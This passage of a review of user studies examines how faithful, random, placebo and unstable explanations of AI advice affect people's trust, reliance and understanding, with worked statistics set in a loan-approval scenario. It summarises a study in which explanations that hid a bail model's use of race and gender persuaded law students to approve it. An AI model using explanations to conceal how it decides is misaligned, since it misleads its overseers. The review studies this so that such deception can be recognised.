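| Placebo and no explanation | The effect of showing something that looks like an explanation |
| Faithful and placebo | The effect of accurate content |
| Unfaithful and faithful | The effect of the explanation error |
| Unfaithful and placebo | Whether false reasons are worse than empty ones |

Suppose the average trust ratings on a five-point scale are 3.2 without an explanation, 3.6 with an uninformative placebo and 3.6 with faithful reasons. Without the placebo group, the researchers would attribute a gain of 0.4 to the faithful reasons, although the placebo had the same effect. Without the no-explanation group, they would see no difference and might conclude that explanations don't affect trust, although both texts raised it by 0.4.

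The idea of a placebo explanation comes from social psychology, where people were more likely to agree to a request that came with a justification, even one that conveyed no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and Buschek (2019) tested the idea with a nutrition recommender, giving one group no explanation, another a placebo and a third a real explanation. Few later studies have done the same, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025).

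Sadeghi and colleagues compared misleading explanations only with no explanation. Their system guessed at random, and a separate program wrote a justification based on similar cases in the data. People who saw the justifications switched to the system's answer more often. Because the experiment had no placebo group, it can't show whether the misleading content persuaded them or whether any text would have.

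Mixing the two kinds of control causes a similar problem. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that about half of comparisons found a gain in trust, but it counts comparisons with no explanation and comparisons with randomly generated explanations together. A gain over no explanation may come from the mere presence of text, which a comparison with randomly generated explanations rules out.

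#### Making a placebo

The simplest placebo is a sentence that gives no reasons, such as "The system reached this recommendation by analysing the application." It contains no false information, but it is shorter and less detailed than a list of three reasons, so people may react to the difference in detail.

Another option is to swap explanations between cases. Swapped explanations match the real ones in length and style, but they can contradict the case the reader is reviewing. An officer who reads about a missed payment will notice if the applicant has never missed one. The bank could reduce this problem by swapping only between applicants with similar records. Swapped explanations also reveal which features the model tends to use, just as the real ones do.

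Whichever placebo the researchers choose, a separate group should rate how convincing it and the real explanation look. If the placebo looks much less convincing, a difference in trust may be due to plausibility rather than accuracy.

### The measures

No single measure covers trust, reliance and understanding.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | A person's stated attitude | What the person does, and whether the AI deserves the trust |
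| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the advice | Whether the advice was right or had any influence |
| Switching | How often a person gives up their own answer for the AI's | Whether the new answer is better |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether people follow right advice and override wrong advice | Whether they understood the explanation |
| Forward simulation | Whether people can predict the model's output | Whether they would use that knowledge in a decision |
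| Joint accuracy | How often the person's final answer is right when they have the AI's help | Which kind of mistake they make |
| Unaided performance afterwards | What people can do once the AI is gone | How well they decide while they have it |

#### Trust questionnaires

Researchers can choose from several published trust questionnaires. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) used an eight-statement scale designed for AI. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues, 2024) describes four older ones, including a scale by Jian and colleagues that many others have borrowed from. One of the four assumes that people already have considerable experience with the system, which rules it out for a short experiment with newcomers.

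Sadeghi and colleagues wrote two statements, one of which was "I trust the system". They excluded people who answered "Don't know", which left 140 of the 162 participants for that statement. If explanations make people less likely to choose "Don't know", excluding those who do can create or hide a difference between groups.

Researchers can also check whether trust matches the AI's reliability by asking people to estimate how often the AI was right and comparing the estimate with its real accuracy. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

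#### Agreement, accuracy and over-reliance

Two groups can make equally good decisions while using the advice very differently. Suppose two groups of officers each approve or refuse 100 applications, and the AI's advice is right for 80 of them. Group A follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Group B follows 68 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. With only two options, overriding wrong advice gives the right answer, so both groups decide 82 applications correctly.

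| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | 76 + 6 = 82% | 68 + 14 = 82% |
| Agreement with the AI | 76 + 14 = 90% | 68 + 6 = 74% |
| Over-reliance | 14 of 20 = 70% | 6 of 20 = 30% |
| Under-reliance | 4 of 80 = 5% | 12 of 80 = 15% |

A study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between the groups. If it reported only agreement, it would show that group A relied on the AI more, but not that the group accepted more than twice as much wrong advice.

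The equal accuracy also depends on the AI being right 80% of the time. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60% and both groups kept the same habits, group A would be right in 69% of cases and group B in 79%. If it rose to 90%, group A would be right in 88.5% and group B in 83.5%. Over-reliance and under-reliance are therefore more useful than joint accuracy for predicting how each group would perform with a better or worse AI.

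Both groups make 18 mistakes, but 14 of group A's come from following wrong advice, while 12 of group B's come from rejecting correct advice. The bank's preference between the groups depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

#### Switching

An officer who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer without it, so agreement alone does not show influence. To test for influence, researchers can ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used such a sequence.

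Suppose that before seeing the advice, each group was right in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI was right, and in 16 of the 20 where it was wrong. Each group therefore disagreed with the AI in 36 cases. Suppose also that nobody changed an answer that matched the AI's.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 26 of 36 = 72% | 10 of 36 = 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right | 16 of 20 = 80% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
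| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 6 of 16 = 38% | 14 of 16 = 88% |

The review calls the measure in the second row relative AI reliance and the one in the third row relative self-reliance. Both measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's. In four of group A's 14 mistakes with wrong advice, the officers had made the same mistake by themselves, so neither measure includes those cases.

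Researchers disagree about how to count such cases. Ten studies in the review count them as over-reliance, which the review calls the traditional view. Ten others take the appropriateness view and exclude them from over-reliance. The remaining two take the dominance view, classifying them as "detrimental reliance" and separating them from cases where the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer.

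The formula for over-reliance also varies. In the review's appendix, it is the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. By this formula, group A's over-reliance is 10 out of 36, or 28%, instead of 70%. Results from two papers are comparable only if both use the same numerator and denominator.

Asking for a first answer has two drawbacks. It may make people think harder than they would at work, where the advice is often on the screen from the start. It also leaves fewer useful cases, because only answers that begin with a disagreement can count towards switching. In Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment, only 473 of 1,296 answers did.

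#### Weight of advice

When people answer with a number, researchers can measure how far they move towards the advice. Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people to estimate how likely two speed daters were to want a second date, and let them revise the estimate after seeing the AI's prediction. The weight of advice is

$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

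Someone who moves from 40% to 55% after advice of 60% has a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. A value above 1 means that the person went further than the AI suggested, and a negative value means that they moved away from the advice. The measure has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A person who goes from 59% to 65% after advice of 60% gets a weight of 6. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix prints the fraction upside down.)

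Ahn and colleagues chose the weight of advice because it depends only on what the person does, while measures of over-reliance also depend on whether the AI was right. But the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the person was right to move toward the AI's answer, so a study of decisions needs to measure accuracy as well. In their experiment, trust measured this way rose without an equal gain in accuracy.

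#### Forward simulation

For a forward simulation test, the bank would hide the AI's recommendation and ask officers to predict it. The explanation must not give the answer away, so it could not include a list headed "reasons for refusal" or red bars for features that counted towards refusal. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the highlighting showed where to look but not whether the curve had a peak or a valley there, so participants still had to work out the rule.

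People can pass this test without being able to say how the AI works. Of the 23 participants who saw fully correct explanations and correctly predicted at least 80% of the test cases, 11 did not name the right rule when Baer and colleagues asked for it. Some may have learned a pattern they couldn't put into words. An open question about how the AI works is a useful addition if at least two people code the answers independently.

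#### Performance after the AI has gone

Explanations might also teach people something about the task, or lead them to stop thinking about it. Researchers can test this by giving people new cases to work on without the AI. According to Baer and colleagues, Spitzer and colleagues did this in an experiment on identifying architectural styles and found that incorrect explanations impaired this later work.

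Researchers need to measure how well participants do the task unaided before introducing the AI, and ideally include a group that practises for the same length of time without it. Otherwise, the researchers can't tell how much people learned from the explanations and how much from practice.

### The sample size

A study with too few people will often miss a real effect. Its power is the probability of finding an effect of a given size if that effect exists. For a comparison of two averages, the number of people needed in each group is about

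$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. To detect a difference of 0.3 points on a trust scale with a standard deviation of 1, a study needs about 175 people per group, or 700 for the bank's four groups. Halving the difference to 0.15 points quadruples the number.

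Eiband and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups and reported similar trust in placebo and real explanations. With ten people per group, a study would detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about one time in ten. The similar ratings could therefore occur whether placebo explanations produce as much trust as real ones or considerably less.

Larger studies can have the same problem once they divide people into groups. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average. Dividing that many people into four equal groups puts about 77 in each, enough to detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations.

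The calculation also depends on a good estimate of the standard deviation. Baer and colleagues assumed 0.173 for the proportion of right predictions, and calculated that 50 people per group would let them detect a drop of 8.6 percentage points with a one-sided test. The actual standard deviation was 0.237 with fully correct explanations and 0.179 at 85% correctness, so they could reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more. They estimated a drop of 6.6 points for this comparison and could not tell whether it was real. A pilot study helps by providing a better estimate of the standard deviation before the sample size is chosen.

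### Showing that an effect is small

Researchers who want to claim that an explanation error does little harm can use a non-inferiority test, because finding no significant difference is not enough to support that claim. The test checks whether they can rule out a drop as large as a margin chosen in advance. The margin should depend on what matters in practice, such as how many extra bad loans the bank would tolerate.

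Suppose the margin is 0.3 points of trust, and the group with unfaithful reasons scores 0.05 points lower than the group with faithful ones. With 175 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the one-sided 95% limit on the drop is about 0.23 points, so the researchers can claim that any loss of trust is smaller than the margin. With 40 people per group and the same difference, the limit is about 0.42 points, which is too high to support that claim.

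Smaller margins require larger studies. If the true difference is zero, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs about 138 people per group for a margin of 0.3 and about 1,240 for a margin of 0.1. This test can only rule out a fall in trust larger than the margin. If an unjustified rise would be as worrying, the researchers need an equivalence test, which sets a limit in both directions.

Baer and colleagues combined an ordinary test with a non-inferiority test. Their margin was 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

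| Did the ordinary test find a drop? | Could they rule out a drop of 10 points or more? | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Meaningful reduction |
| Yes | Yes | Small but detectable |
| No | Yes | No meaningful difference |
| No | No | Inconclusive |

Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% reduced accuracy by an estimated 1.9 points. A drop of 10 points could be ruled out, so the difference was judged not meaningful. The result for the step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. The step from 85% to 70%, with an estimated drop of 8.1 points, was labeled a "meaningful reduction". That label overstates the result, because it requires only that a drop exists and might exceed 10 points.

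In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a Bayesian version of the same idea to test written explanations of electricity forecasts. They treated a change in accuracy of up to about five percentage points as practically no effect, and required a 95% probability that the true effect lay within that range. The probability was only 34.8% when they compared forecasts accompanied by a full set of data and a written explanation to forecasts with neither. They found no significant improvement, but they did not show that there was none.

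### The analysis and common faults

Researchers should choose one main outcome before they see the data. With seven independent measures and a significance level of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 30%. They should also set the exclusion rules in advance and report how many people left each group. Sadeghi and colleagues excluded 99 of 261 people, 91 of them because their answers were incomplete. If people find one display more tiring and give up more often, those who remain in that group may be unusually patient.

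Several other faults can spoil a study:

- **Calling task accuracy trust.** Accuracy depends on the AI and on the person's own skill as well as on trust. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues proposed a trust score that combines the user's decisions to trust with the AI's correctness, and illustrated it with a user who trusts every prediction. This user scores 0.67 with an AI that is right half the time and 0.97 with one that is right in 757 of 809 cases, although the user's behaviour is the same. In the two-group example, groups A and B score 0.89 and 0.88, so the combined score hides the difference in over-reliance.

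- **Treating repeated answers from one person as independent.** Fifty people who give 20 answers each produce 1,000 answers, but a trusting person tends to trust every time. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each person their own starting level. If the researchers want to generalise beyond the cases they used, the model should treat the cases in the same way.

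- **Comparing explainers that also differ in appearance.** If people do better with SHAP than with a saliency map, the reason may be that a short bar chart is easier to read than a cloud of pixels. Baer and colleagues make this objection to earlier studies that looked for a link between the faithfulness of different methods and people's performance. Showing every explanation with the same colours, length and number of features removes much of the problem.

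- **Letting another feature of the display vary with the AI's correctness.** In Sadeghi and colleagues' stroke cases, both right predictions came with a list of similar features, and both wrong ones came with a description of what would have changed the prediction. Those cases can't separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of the type of explanation.

- **Using language models in place of people.** Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgments from two language models, which stood in for readers without technical knowledge. This makes it cheap to try out a design, but the results describe how those two models respond to explanations, and only an experiment with people can show whether loan officers respond in the same way.

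## What faulty and changing explanations do to trust

A loan officer can judge a model's explanation only by whether the reason looks sensible, whether the advice looks right and, if they remember the previous reason, whether it has changed. Researchers have varied all three, and their results seem contradictory at first. Random explanations lowered trust in one experiment and made no detectable difference in another. In a third, almost nobody wanted to use a model after seeing how it worked, but most people were willing to use it when its real reasons were hidden.

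### Random highlights on tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then to label them again with a classifier's help. Faithful explanations highlighted the four words that mattered most to the classifier, and random ones highlighted four words chosen at random. After exclusions, 286 people remained, about 32 for each combination of classifier and explanation. Their average trust scores on a 19-statement questionnaire were as follows.

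| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

No explanation raised reported trust in any classifier. Random highlights led to clearly lower trust than faithful ones only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, where the gap was 0.4 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. The classifier's accuracy mattered more, with trust in the best and worst classifiers differing by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

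People's ratings of how well they understood the system suggest why the middle classifier, at 76%, was different. With that classifier, the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.8 for faithful highlights and 2.9 for random ones. With the 97% classifier, the averages were 3.9 and 3.7, so people seem hardly to have noticed that the highlights were random. The 76% classifier got three or four of the 15 tweets wrong, which gave people more cause to check the highlighted words for an explanation. With the 3% classifier, trust was already so low that a bad explanation could do little further damage.

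Faithful highlights lowered trust in the 97% classifier as much as random ones did. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect an algorithm to reason as they do, while the classifier relied on statistical patterns that can look odd. If so, people judged the explanations poorly because they looked strange, whether or not they were faithful.

The random highlights also carried some information. When the researchers gave the classifiers only the four random words from each tweet, the label stayed the same in 72% to 77% of cases, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. Tweets are short, so four words often include an important one. Highlights with no information might have lowered trust further.

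People's behaviour did not match the trust they reported. The researchers counted how often someone gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% accurate classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with no explanation, although the people without explanations had reported the most trust. But this classifier made so few errors that each person had only about one chance to make this mistake, so each percentage rests on roughly 32 answers. With the 76% accurate classifier, the rate was 11% to 13% in all three groups. Random highlights lowered reported trust in that classifier but did not make people less likely to give up a right answer for its wrong one. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

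### Faulty maps on photographs

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, made the errors easier to see. Their participants guessed the ages of people in photographs after seeing a model's guess. Some also saw one of three kinds of saliency map:

- a faithful map, which mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face
- a map from a second model, which had learned from doctored photographs to use the brightness of the background, so that the map often highlighted the background as well as the face
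- random patches of colour near the edge of the picture, away from the face.

The guesses always came from the same model, so only the maps differed. The experiment had 1,058 participants, about 83 in each group.

Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the model's. A shorter distance means more trust. Compared with people who saw the model's guess and no map, the results were:

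| Map | Change in distance from the model's guess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.4 years closer | 1.1 closer to 0.4 further |
| From the second model | 0.5 years further | 0.4 closer to 1.2 further |
| Random | 0.5 years further | 0.3 closer to 1.5 further |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences between the maps. Chu and colleagues correctly conclude that faulty explanations did not significantly decrease trust, but this does not mean the loss was negligible. All three estimates point in the expected direction, and the interval for random maps includes a loss of 1.5 years. The researchers designed the study to detect a one-year difference, and their results can't rule out a loss of that size.

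Participants also rated the explanations on a seven-point scale, giving faithful maps 5.37, maps from the second model 5.05 and random maps 4.71. The question asked both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. People may therefore have found even random patches fairly reasonable, or they may have rated them well partly because they were easy to understand.

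The comments show that some people did notice. One participant described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model had done badly at recognising faces, but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. This person could reject the explanation and still accept the advice because they could check the advice against the photograph.

Chu and colleagues expected faulty maps to do more harm if people did not know how accurate the model was. They tested this by withholding the accuracy from two more groups. These groups' answers were 0.3 to 0.4 years further from the model's guess than those of people who saw no map, but the difference was again not significant.

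These results are consistent with Nourani and colleagues' finding that people gave low estimates of a model's accuracy when its explanations made little sense. Someone can think less of a model and still give an answer close to its guess.

### Explanations that sound right

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but have no connection with the model. Participants listened to 20 seconds of each of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics, and decided whether the song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half of the time and contradicted about half of their answers. One group saw only the predictions. The other also read justifications by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the reason for the prediction.

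Fewer people followed the AI's suggestions in the group given bogus explanations than in the other group. The group given bogus explanations was also more critical of the AI's performance, yet reported more trust in it.

The evidence for both findings is weak. Eighty people finished the task, but only 31 completed the trust questionnaire, 16 who saw no explanations and 15 who did. A study with groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and the people who answered may have differed from those who did not. The groups also differed before seeing any AI predictions. The people who would later get explanations were right about 70% of the songs, against 63% in the other group, and they took longer to answer. They may have followed the AI less because they were better at the task or more careful.

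Attentive participants could also have noticed that some of the explanations cited information the AI didn't have. The researchers told them that the AI knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but one explanation praised the singer's emotive delivery and the song's upbeat tempo.

#### Race and gender in a bail model

The strongest effect of plausibility appears in an experiment on pretrial release. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) describes its 41 participants as domain experts. All were law students who reported at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender but not the two facts the students considered most relevant, previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

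Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender shown? | Jail record and missed court dates shown? | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
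| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The students' decisions depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared, and their written reasons confirmed this. Adding two relevant facts did not make the model acceptable while race and gender were listed. It may have helped once they were removed, but with about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people. The difference between 10% and 70% is much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time if both groups had ten people.

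All three explanations reproduced at least 97% of the model's predictions, so they would all have passed a check that only compared predictions. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The experiment's design may have enlarged the effect. The same students had earlier told the researchers which facts a bail model should and should not use, which could have made them more alert to race and gender. They also saw no predictions for individual defendants, so they had little to judge the model by except the explanation and how closely it was said to match the model. Chu and colleagues' participants could also judge the model by the photograph and guess they saw each time.

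### Explanations that change between similar cases

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied both the faithfulness and the stability of explanations in a single study of 30 people. Participants predicted school students' grades from ten facts, such as study time and absences, with the help of explanations in the style of LIME or SHAP. To test stability, the researchers made two small successive changes to a student's record and showed an updated LIME explanation after each. The feature weights shifted slightly in the stable version and a great deal in the unstable one. The researchers set these shifts by hand, so they may be larger or smaller than those of a real explainer.

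Reported trust did not differ significantly between stable and unstable explanations, even though people saw the explanations change. It also did not differ significantly between faithful explanations, deliberately altered ones and no explanation. With 30 people, a paired comparison can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a smaller loss of trust.

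The second measure, which Wang and colleagues call behaviour-based trust, did show a difference in favour of stable explanations (t = 3.842, p < 0.001). They conclude that stability increases trust. But they define the measure as the share of a person's decisions that were appropriate, which is a measure of performance. Someone could make better predictions with stable explanations simply because they are easier to learn from, and someone who completely trusted a misleading explanation would get a low score.

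The faithfulness statistics have a separate problem, because they treat repeated scores from the same people as if they came from different people. Wang and colleagues compared the behaviour-based scores for faithful, altered and absent explanations and reported F(2, 87) = 3.839 for LIME and 10.500 for SHAP. The 87 degrees of freedom would be correct for 90 people split into three groups, but the study had 30 people who were each scored under all three conditions, so the figure should be 58. This mistake doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect, since ignoring the pairing often makes a test less sensitive. The stability result comes from a paired test and doesn't have this problem.

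#### Watching a model learn

Changing explanations had a much more visible effect in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018). Seventeen undergraduates watched a machine learn to classify 3×3-pixel black-and-white pictures. The researchers told them the correct rule, that a picture is positive if both top corners are white.

The students saw three sessions of five rounds each. Every session used the same pictures and the same machine answers, of which the first three were wrong and the last two were right. The first session had no explanations. In the second, the explanation highlighted the two pixels that mattered most, which were the two top corners in the last two rounds. In the third, the highlights never settled on the corners.

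| Question | No explanations | Explanations settled on the rule | Explanations did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the machine learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten more pictures? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The percentages in the second row correspond to 6, 11 and 2 of the 17 students. The fall from 11 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from 6 to 2 could be. Even if only four students changed their minds, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

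The bottom row shows that fewer students wanted further evidence when the explanations did not settle. Teso and Kersting interpret this as confident distrust.

The effect can't all be attributed to instability, because the highlights in the third session were still on the wrong pixels at the end, and the students knew which pixels were right. They could have reached the same conclusion from the last picture alone. To separate the effect of changing explanations from the effect of wrong ones, a further session would need explanations that settled early on the wrong pixels. If belief in the machine fell just as far, the changes would have had no additional effect.

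### New reasons after an update

*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) came closest to separating the effect of changed explanations from that of implausible ones. Its three experiments had 361, 394 and 412 participants, all recruited online. In each, participants made 15 decisions with an AI's help, heard that the AI was being updated, and made 15 more. The explanation for each decision named the two features that contributed most to the AI's prediction.

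After the update, one group saw the same two features that the old model would have given. A second group usually saw one of them replaced, and a third usually saw both replaced. The AI's predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in trust had to come from the features they were shown.

The first experiment was about whether mushrooms were poisonous, which most people know little about. The other two were about whether borrowers would default. A pilot study with 184 people had found that income, credit score and loan size seemed relevant to default, while the borrower's state, the month of the loan and the month the borrower first opened a credit account did not. In one loan experiment, the reasons changed from irrelevant to relevant, and in the other they changed from relevant to irrelevant.

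The table compares growth in reported trust between people whose reasons changed almost completely and those whose reasons stayed the same. Differences are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | All participants | Participants who had learned the old patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Loans, reasons became relevant | +0.27 (0.00 to 0.53) | +0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) |
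| Loans, reasons became irrelevant | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) |

Changes of about the same size therefore raised trust in one experiment, lowered it in another and had no reliable effect in the third. The effect depended on whether the new reasons agreed better or worse with what people already believed about loans. The evidence for this is borderline across all participants, but clearer among those who had learned the old patterns, meaning that they correctly answered all three questions about them before the update. Wang and Yin asked these questions before the groups' experiences diverged, so it is fair to compare only the people who passed.

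People's rate of agreement with the AI did not reliably change in any of the experiments. Wang and Yin made the changes far more obvious than most real updates would be, and argue that subtler changes are therefore unlikely to affect agreement either. This is reasonable for short online tasks. But participants never found out whether the AI was right, so the results are weaker evidence about an officer who uses the same system for months and learns how its advice turned out.

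The new explanations were also not errors, because the researchers actually retrained the model on different data each time and used SHAP to explain the result. In the second loan experiment, trust fell because the explanation showed that a model had started to rely on the borrower's state and the month of the loan. Whether the fall was deserved depends on whether those facts helped predict default. Wang and Yin point out that an updated model may have found a real pattern that people don't know about, in which case trust may fall for no good reason.

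### Do people react to what looks wrong?

These results may mean that people lose trust when an explanation looks wrong to them, whether or not it is faithful. If so, unstable explanations would reduce trust only among people who see more than one, and mainly when one of them looks wrong.

| Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues: lower estimates of accuracy when explanations made little sense | Yes |
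| Papenmeier and colleagues: random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier | Yes |
| Papenmeier and colleagues: faithful and random highlights lowered trust in the 97% classifier equally | Yes, if both looked odd |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani: false explanations won approval by leaving out race and gender | Yes |
| Teso and Kersting: belief fell when highlights stayed on the wrong pixels | Yes |
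| Wang and Yin: reported trust followed the plausibility of the new reasons | Yes |
| Wang and Yin: agreement with the AI did not change | No |
| Chu and colleagues: no significant loss of trust from patches on the background | No, unless the effect was too small to detect |
| Wang and colleagues: no difference in reported trust despite visible fluctuations | Only if the fluctuating weights did not look wrong |
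| Spillner and colleagues: more reported trust but less following with plausible text | In part |

Most of the results that fit the pattern concern what people reported or believed, while two of the clearest exceptions concern how closely they followed the advice. An officer may dislike a reason and still accept the recommendation, particularly if the application supports it on other grounds. In the bail experiment, students decided whether to deploy a model, which is closer to an action than a rating is. But the decision was hypothetical, and the students had no predictions to judge the model by.

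The stakes may also affect how much attention people pay to explanations. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, the source of the idea of placebo explanations, in which people paid attention to the reason for a request when complying had greater consequences. Chu and colleagues' participants were guessing strangers' ages, which has few consequences. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans might take more notice of a strange explanation than they did.

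These studies also don't always separate trust in the model from trust in the explanation. The questionnaire that Wang and colleagues used asked about "the ML explanation system", which could mean either. If the map highlights a random patch of wall, the explainer has failed, but the model may still be estimating ages well. It is sensible to ignore the map and judge the guess, so steady trust was a reasonable response. In the bail experiment, the explanation looked fine but the model was at fault, so the higher trust in it was a mistake.

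Relying on plausibility therefore protects people only from errors that look like errors. It also penalises faithful explanations of unusual but accurate models.

### When users can notice that an explanation has changed

People can notice that explanations are unstable only when they see two for the same case, or for cases so similar that the reasons should match. A loan officer sees hundreds of explanations, but each is about a different applicant, so the officer would expect the reasons to differ.

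To notice a change, the person also has to remember the first explanation. Wang and Yin made this easy by repeating three patterns over 15 decisions. Even so, only 27% to 29% of participants answered all three questions about the patterns correctly. In the mushroom experiment and the first loan experiment, participants who missed at least one question did not reliably report larger changes when the reasons had been replaced. In the second loan experiment, only those who had answered all three correctly clearly noticed the replacement.

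Even someone who notices a change has to decide what it means. An applicant refused twice in six months for different reasons may assume that the bank has a new model or that their circumstances have changed. Wang and Yin's participants knew about the update, and the more the explanations seemed to have changed, the more they tended to think that the AI had become more accurate. This is only a correlation among people who had learned the old patterns, but it suggests that announcing an update can make a change look like an improvement when it might otherwise look like a fault.

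Finally, people need some knowledge of the subject to judge whether the new reasons are better or worse. Participants in the mushroom experiment could tell that the explanations had changed, but had little basis for judging whether the texture of a cap was a better reason than the shape of a stalk.

None of the three studies of changing explanations tested the clearest kind of instability, in which rerunning the explanation method gives different reasons for the same decision by the same model. Teso and Kersting used a model that was still learning, Wang and Yin retrained theirs, and Wang and colleagues edited the students' records. The German Credit applicant whose two SHAP runs had no top-three reason in common would be a good case to show loan officers. All six reasons are ordinary grounds for refusing credit, so neither list would look wrong by itself. Any loss of trust would have to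 come from seeing the two lists side by side.

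## What faulty explanations do to understanding and decisions

A faulty explanation can do harm even if it doesn't change how much a loan officer trusts the AI. The officer may form a false idea of how the model works, reject good advice, or become worse at judging applications without the AI. Wrong advice can cause some of the same harms, so experiments need to separate its effects from those of faulty explanations.

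### Slightly misplaced highlighting

The experiment by Baer and colleagues measures lost understanding most clearly, because the simulated AI was always right and only the position of the highlighting varied. Each of the 200 participants predicted which class the AI would choose for 20 training curves and saw the AI's choice after each one. They then predicted 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

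| Share of the highlighting in the right place | People | Average accuracy on the test curves | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

A 30-point peak or valley in a 200-point curve determined the class. At 70% correctness, the highlighting still covered about 21 of those 30 points, plus nine points beside them. This shift removed about three quarters of people's advantage over guessing.

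#### Why the result at 85% is inconclusive

People whose explanations were 85% correct scored 6.6 percentage points lower than people whose explanations were fully correct. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points, or about three more mistakes in 20 predictions, to a gain of 1.7. The drop was not statistically significant in the ordinary test, but the non-inferiority test could not rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

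The estimate is imprecise because people's scores varied so much. The scores of the 51 people given fully correct explanations formed two clusters. Of them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. A group's average therefore depended heavily on how many of its members happened to work out the rule. With this much variation, detecting a true drop of 6.6 points with 80% power would take about 125 people per group, even with the study's one-sided test.

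At 85% correctness, naming the rule was also a less reliable sign of good predictions. Only 8 of the 17 people who named it predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, compared with 12 of 14 at full correctness. The misplaced highlighting may have made the rule harder to apply. Some people may also have named the rule without fully understanding it, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a right answer.

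#### A threshold or a floor?

Accuracy fell by 14.6 points between 100% and 70% correctness (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), but by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues infer a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference, but say their data can't locate it more precisely. They also note that nobody in the two lowest groups scored above 75%, which suggests that faulty highlighting reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

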